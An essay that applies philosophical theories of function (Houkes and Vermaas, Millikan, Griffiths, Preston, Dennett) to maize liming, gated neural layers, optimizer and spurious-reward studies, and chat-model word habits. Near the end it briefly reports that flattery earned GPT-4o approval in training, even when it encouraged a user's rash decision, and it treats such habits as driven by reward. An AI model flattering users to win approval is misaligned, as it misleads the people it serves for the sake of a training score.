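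AdamW's long popularity was better justified than many of its challengers' results suggested, but optimizer rankings depend on the conditions. Muon did best with moderate amounts of training text, but two other optimizers overtook it with more. A separate study ranked Muon below Mars, an optimizer that Wen and colleagues found slower than Muon. They suspect the results differ because that study used much smaller batches. Wen and colleagues tested no models above 1.2 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether the makers of Kimi K2, a much larger model, gained anything by adopting a variant of Muon.

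### Better scores from random rewards

A model's scores can improve even when its training signal is useless. When engineers train a language model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, they usually reward only correct answers. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) used random or incorrect rewards instead. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), models in the Qwen2.5-Math family still became substantially more accurate.

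*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) describes three such rewards. One gives each answer a 1 or a 0 at random, with equal probability. Another gives a point only to wrong answers. The third rewards the model for repeating a wrong answer that it often gives.

Training a model with random rewards should not teach it any mathematics. The training method compares each answer's reward with the rewards for the other answers in its group. If four answers receive 1, 1, 0 and 0, training makes the first two more probable and the last two less probable. Since a correct answer is no more likely than a wrong one to receive a 1, these changes should cancel out on average.

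*Reasoning or Memorization?* proposes that the tests were contaminated, meaning the model had already seen the problems during earlier training. Reinforcement learning could then improve its scores by making it more likely to recall memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* attributes this recall to changes in particular layers. But in its tests, it treats problems that the model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards as memorised, and some of those could be lucky guesses or real improvements.

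*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers an explanation that does not require contamination. The training method limits, or clips, how far each update can change the model. For each word fragment, it uses

min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*)*A*)

where *ρ* is the fragment's new probability divided by its old one, and *A* is positive if the answer scored above its group's average. If *ε* is 0.2, training stops pushing up a rewarded fragment once its probability has risen by 20%. A fragment with a probability of 0.01 reaches that limit at 0.012. One with a probability of 0.9 can never reach it, because even a probability of 1 is only 11% higher. The limit therefore restrains rare choices more than common ones, and random rewards could strengthen the model's existing preferences.

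*Exploration vs Exploitation* describes random rewards as mainly changing the model's entropy, which is how widely it spreads probability across possible outputs. Lower entropy would raise scores if the model's most likely approach was usually right and reduce them if it was usually wrong, which might explain why one family of models benefited. The paper also cautions that low entropy can keep a model stuck on poor solutions and cannot replace informative rewards.

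The two explanations are compatible, since a memorised answer may be one the model already tends to give. *Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that its training data were not contaminated, because the datasets do not appear among the published sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This argument depends on the list being complete, and uncontaminated training problems would not by themselves rule out memorised test problems. Scoring the models on problems written after their original training would be more informative, because memorised answers could not explain any benefit from random rewards on those problems.

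### Separating working features from idle ones

An ablation is more informative when something suitable replaces the missing feature. Comparing a model before and after reinforcement learning would make a random reward look useful. Comparing the trained model with one trained on a different random reward would show that the particular scores made no difference. Sham treatments serve the same purpose in medicine. Even a simple trial can show that an old custom does not work, though people may ignore the result. For millennia, owners have treated lame working horses with cautery, the deliberate burning of tissue. Many still do, according to Tanaka and colleagues, although trials have shown that it does not work.

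Researchers disagree about how to make such comparisons fair. Narang and colleagues kept the settings fixed because they thought a useful change should work without special adjustment. Wen and colleagues tuned every optimizer because fixed settings can favour one over another. Fixed settings show what engineers can expect if they add a feature to an existing system, while separate tuning shows how good each version can become. Tuning only the new version shows neither. In traditional crafts, the comparison may instead favour the old feature, because generations of makers have adjusted the rest of the design to suit it. A bow maker who tries a new kind of wood should therefore also be free to change the bow's thickness and string.

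Trying a feature in a new setting can reveal benefits and failures that its original setting hid. Europeans ran such a test unintentionally when they adopted maize without the lime treatment. Pellagra spread among the poor, which eventually revealed that the treatment had been preventing the disease. Engineers can test a feature in a different program, in a larger model or on new problems. But a feature that is useless in a new setting may still work in the old one. Outriggers, for example, still worked for builders who lacked New Zealand's large trees.

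## What a feature is for when nobody intended its effect

A controlled comparison can show what a feature does, but many features do several things at once. Lime makes maize easier to grind and also releases niacin. Traditional cooks could not have known about the niacin, so it is unclear whether releasing it is a function of the lime or a lucky side effect.

Philosophers disagree about what determines a feature's function when nobody intended its effect. Some consider the beliefs and plans of designers and users, others the history of copying, and some also what a thing contributes now. Their examples are usually objects such as corkscrews, plates and racing cars. The conclusions below about maize, gated layers and goblins apply their definitions to new cases, and the philosophers might not accept them.

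### Functions that depend on plans

Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, tie an artifact's function to a use plan, a series of actions that someone takes with objects to reach a goal. A plan for making coffee, for example, includes pouring water into the pot and putting grounds in the filter. On their account, someone is justified in treating a capacity as an object's function if she meets three conditions. She believes that the object has the capacity and that the plan works partly because of it. She can justify those beliefs. And she either passed the plan and the beliefs on to others, or received the plan with testimony that its designer held those beliefs.

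One object can therefore have different functions in different plans. An aspirin tablet is a painkiller for someone with a headache and a blood thinner for someone who takes a low dose every day. A car also makes noise and pollutes, but its function is to transport people. In *Technical Functions* (2010), Houkes and Vermaas count inventors as designers, but also consumers who find a new use for a product, such as parents who use a telephone to listen to a sleeping child.

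Some philosophers require less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Karen Neander's view that a designer need only believe or hope that an artifact will have the desired effect.

Opaque features are the hardest cases for such accounts. Griffiths (1993), in *Functional Analysis and Proper Functions*, describes a tool that people improve by trial and error. They try several shapes and copy the best-balanced one more than the others until it becomes the norm, though they may never notice that its balance makes it better. Griffiths argues that the shape still has the function of balancing the tool.

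Houkes and Vermaas could reply that the makers believe the shape makes the tool work better, and that making it work better is the shape's function for them. Balancing the tool would become a function only when someone understood that effect and passed the idea on. This reply is consistent, but under it a feature's function is no longer tied to the reason the feature exists.

Beth Preston raises a different objection in *Of marigold beer* (2003), arguing that accounts like this one fail to separate an artifact's lasting, proper functions from its passing uses. Houkes and Vermaas count a use as proper if it follows a plan that society has established, typically because recognised designers made the plan. Opening paint cans is therefore not a proper use of a screwdriver, even though people use screwdrivers that way.

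### Functions that depend on past success

*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) explains function mainly by the history of copying. Very roughly, an item has a function if it is a copy of earlier items that performed that function, and it exists because they performed it. This is the idea behind the term "selected function". Millikan applies it to organs, artifacts, customs, words and learned behaviours.

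Her account explains how something can fail at its function. A defective can opener may never open a can, but opening cans is still its function. If function depended only on what an object can do now, it would be hard to explain what is wrong with the can opener.

Griffiths's version accounts for features that people no longer select for the original reason. It counts an effect as a feature's function if we must mention that effect to explain how recent selection has kept the feature around. Māori pendants shaped like fish hooks therefore no longer have the function of catching fish, because people have long chosen them as decoration.

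A function can also change while the feature stays the same. Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, gives the example of the Basset Hound's long ears. Breeders first selected long ears because they trap scent, which helps the dog track small game. Breeders now select them because people find them cute.

Eaton considers makers fairly reliable guides to function, since they usually do the selecting and know which effect they wanted. Opaque features are an exception, because a maker may copy a successful tool without knowing which effect made it successful.

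New inventions are a problem for this approach because they have no history of copying. If a Cremonese maker accidentally cut an f-hole too long and the violin became louder, the extra length would have no selected function until someone copied it for that effect. Millikan solves the problem for deliberate inventions by adding "derived" functions, which bring intentions back in. A new kind of can opener gets its function from the intention that produced it, even if it does not work.

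Another objection concerns an exact double of a person that forms by chance from scattered molecules. Its heart would pump blood but would have no function, because it has no ancestors. Millikan accepts this. She compares the double's heart to fool's gold, which looks like gold but isn't, and points out that nothing nearly so complex has ever arisen without the right kind of history.

False beliefs make it harder to say what an object is for. People make fertility talismans to ensure fertility, and it seems odd to deny that this is their function. But no talisman has ever ensured fertility, so past success cannot explain why people keep copying them. Philosophers call this a phantom function. Griffiths discusses a similar case, a racing car whose tapered tail was meant to reduce drag but never did. He argues that the designer selected the tail from imagined alternatives, and that it performed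 its function only in the designer's mind.

In another of his examples, pigeon breeders select long tails because they wrongly think these make the birds faster. The tail's function as an artifact is to increase speed, while its biological function is to make people wrongly think it is useful. The shoulder blade used by Naskapi hunters might be similar. The hunters thought its function was to locate caribou, but if Henrich's conjecture is right, its selected function was to make their choices unpredictable.

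### Functions in present use

Preston accepts both selected functions and functions that depend on what a thing does now. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she would say that plates have the proper function of holding food because people have reproduced them for that purpose. Plates also have what she calls system functions, such as catching water under a potted plant or pressing moisture out of tofu.

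She takes the second idea from Robert Cummins, who defines a part's function as its contribution to something a larger system does. He developed this account for biology, but it applies easily to artifacts. It also suits opaque features, because a part can contribute even if nobody knows that it does.

System functions are too easy to acquire. Griffiths mentions a bit of dirt that gets stuck in a pipe and happens to act as a one-way valve. Millikan points out that, by Cummins's definition, clouds arguably have the function of making rain, though they have no purpose. Present use is also a poor guide to what an object is supposed to do. Eaton cites a survey in which only one paper clip in ten held papers together.

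Preston can answer that proper functions, not system functions, are meant to set a standard. Phantom functions are harder for her, since a fertility talisman has no record of success and does not contribute to fertility now. She later proposed a criterion under which phantom functions can be proper functions. *The Problem of Phantom Functions* objects that this criterion cannot explain why an object is supposed to do anything.

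### Reasons that nobody has thought of

Daniel Dennett argues that a feature can have a reason that nobody has ever thought of, which he calls a "free-floating rationale". One of his examples is boats, for which he draws on Alain's argument that the sea selects them. On this view, seaworthiness can be the reason for a hull's shape even if no builder ever thought of it.

Dennett argues that a feature can have a reason that nobody thought of, which he calls a free-floating rationale. He agrees that natural selection has no mind and says that it "discovers" reasons only in a loose sense. He compares these rationales to centres of gravity, which asteroids had long before there were physicists to calculate them. The comparison makes the idea less mysterious but doesn't make such reasons easier to identify. Anyone who says that a hull has its shape because it stays afloat must still show that other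 shapes disappeared because they sank, and not because of fashion or a shortage of timber.

### Lime, dough and niacin

On Houkes and Vermaas's account, lime's traditional function is to loosen maize hulls and improve dough, because cooks knew about those effects and used them. Releasing niacin could become a function only after scientists discovered its importance. A nutritionist who now teaches people to treat maize with lime to prevent pellagra gives the lime a second function, much as aspirin gained one when doctors began prescribing it to prevent blood clots.

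On a selected-effect account, the function of liming maize depends on why the practice spread and lasted. If cooks copied their neighbours because limed maize made better tortillas, releasing niacin was a benefit but not the selected function. If people copied families who were healthier because of the niacin, or if better-fed communities grew faster and passed on their cooking, releasing niacin was a selected function.

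The health advantage could have been too small for anyone to notice. If communities using lime started as half of a population and grew 0.1% a year faster than the rest, they would make up about 73% of it after 1,000 years.

Both explanations may be true, and the order of events matters. Griffiths points out that selection needs variation, so if the practice had already spread to every village because it made better dough, there would have been no villages without lime for selection to act against. Niacin could still have become part of the explanation later, if families who stopped using lime fell ill and either died out or took it up again. As with the Basset's ears, the lime would then have gained a function while the recipe stayed the same.

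For Preston, releasing niacin can be a system function of lime regardless of the custom's history, because it contributes to a diet that keeps people healthy. Releasing niacin contributes much less for someone who eats plenty of meat. Dennett could say there was always a good reason to use lime, but whether that reason explains the custom still depends on its history.

### What evidence would decide the maize case

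Interviews with cooks would show what they intend the lime to do, but not why earlier generations copied the practice. Finding that people who depend heavily on maize are more likely to use lime would not be enough either, because they make more dough as well as having more to gain from the niacin.

Researchers would need cases in which only one of the benefits matters. People who eat maize mainly as porridge, for example, or who have another way to remove the hulls, gain little from lime in the kitchen. If such people had little other food and kept using lime for generations, niacin would be a plausible explanation. If they usually stopped using lime as soon as they got better mills, the convenience probably mattered more. Lime use among people with plenty of meat or fish would also suggest that they used it for the dough.

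To establish selection for health, researchers would also have to show that communities without lime shrank or copied healthier neighbours. That Europeans long failed to adopt lime is only weak evidence against such copying, because those with pellagra had no healthy, lime-using neighbours to copy.

For now, better dough is the safer answer, because the way cooks adjust the recipe suggests that they pay attention to the dough. The chemistry does not show that niacin affected whom people copied.

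### A gate kept for lower loss

Gated layers fit Houkes and Vermaas's account well, because engineers do not need to know how a gate works to be justified in using it. Shazeer's comparison gave engineers reason to believe that gates lower a language model's loss, and that belief spread through papers and shared code. *The physical connection* (2006) examines Houkes and Vermaas's theory from an engineer's point of view and finds that, for components, it can accommodate the view that function comes from physical structure. A gate is a calculation rather than a physical part, but engineers similarly expect its effect to come from its design, not from anyone's beliefs.

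On a selected-effect account, lowering the loss is also a function of the gate, because it helps explain why engineers copied the gate. The account allows for functions that nobody has identified. If Queiruga is right that gates lower the loss by fitting curves more closely, then fitting curves was already a function of the gate when Shazeer attributed its success to divine benevolence. Similarly, the balance of Griffiths's tool explains why people copy the tool, even if nobody notices the balance.

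The same reasoning does not necessarily apply to every detail of the layer. The gate has a selected function, but Swish's difference from GELU has none if Swish spread only because successful models happened to use it.

A component that lowered the loss without making the model more useful would still have the selected function of lowering the loss, but it would not perform the function its designers intended.

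### Creature metaphors and scores

OpenAI wanted playful answers, not goblins in particular, so the creature metaphors had no function in its plans. Some users may have since given them a function. Anyone who runs the published command to bring the creatures back plans to use them for amusement.

The closest precedent for a selected-effect account is Millikan's inclusion of learned behaviours. An animal that learns to press a lever for food does not copy its earlier presses. The reward strengthens whatever produced them, so similar presses follow. Training a chat model likewise adjusts its parameters and does not copy earlier uses of "goblin". If this kind of reinforcement can give an animal's behaviour a function, it is hard to see why it could not give one to a chat model's word habit.

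Whether the creature words had a selected function depends on what raised the reward score for Nerdy answers, which is unsettled. If the words themselves raised it, doing so was their selected function in those answers. If playfulness raised it, the words were a hitchhiking feature and had no selected function. In either case, they had no selected function in answers outside the Nerdy personality.

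Saying that a feature has the function of raising a score may seem too generous, because by the same logic a remedy that spreads by failing to cure people would have the function of prolonging illness. Griffiths's account suggests a way to avoid this. He says that an artifact's features usually help it get copied by helping it do what people want, whereas the remedy gets copied by failing to do that. A feature that raises a score would also fail this condition if the score didn't match what users want.

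He also defines a function relative to a particular kind of system. The galls on an oak have a function for the wasps whose genes produce them, but none for the tree. Some genes spread by getting into more than their share of sex cells, even though this harms the animal that carries them. Similarly, a trait can have a function in training without having one for users. If flattery earned GPT-4o more approval, gaining approval was its selected function in training, even when it encouraged a user to make a rash decision.

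This relative sense of function is more useful for understanding trained models. It explains why a habit persists and implies that the habit may return if engineers suppress it but leave the reward in place. It gives no reason to think the habit is good for anyone.

A hitchhiking feature can still have a system function, as when a goblin makes an answer funnier. It can also acquire a selected function later. Griffiths notes that traits sometimes spread as side effects and only then become useful. If OpenAI started choosing training examples because users enjoyed the goblins, amusing users would become a selected function of goblins in later models.
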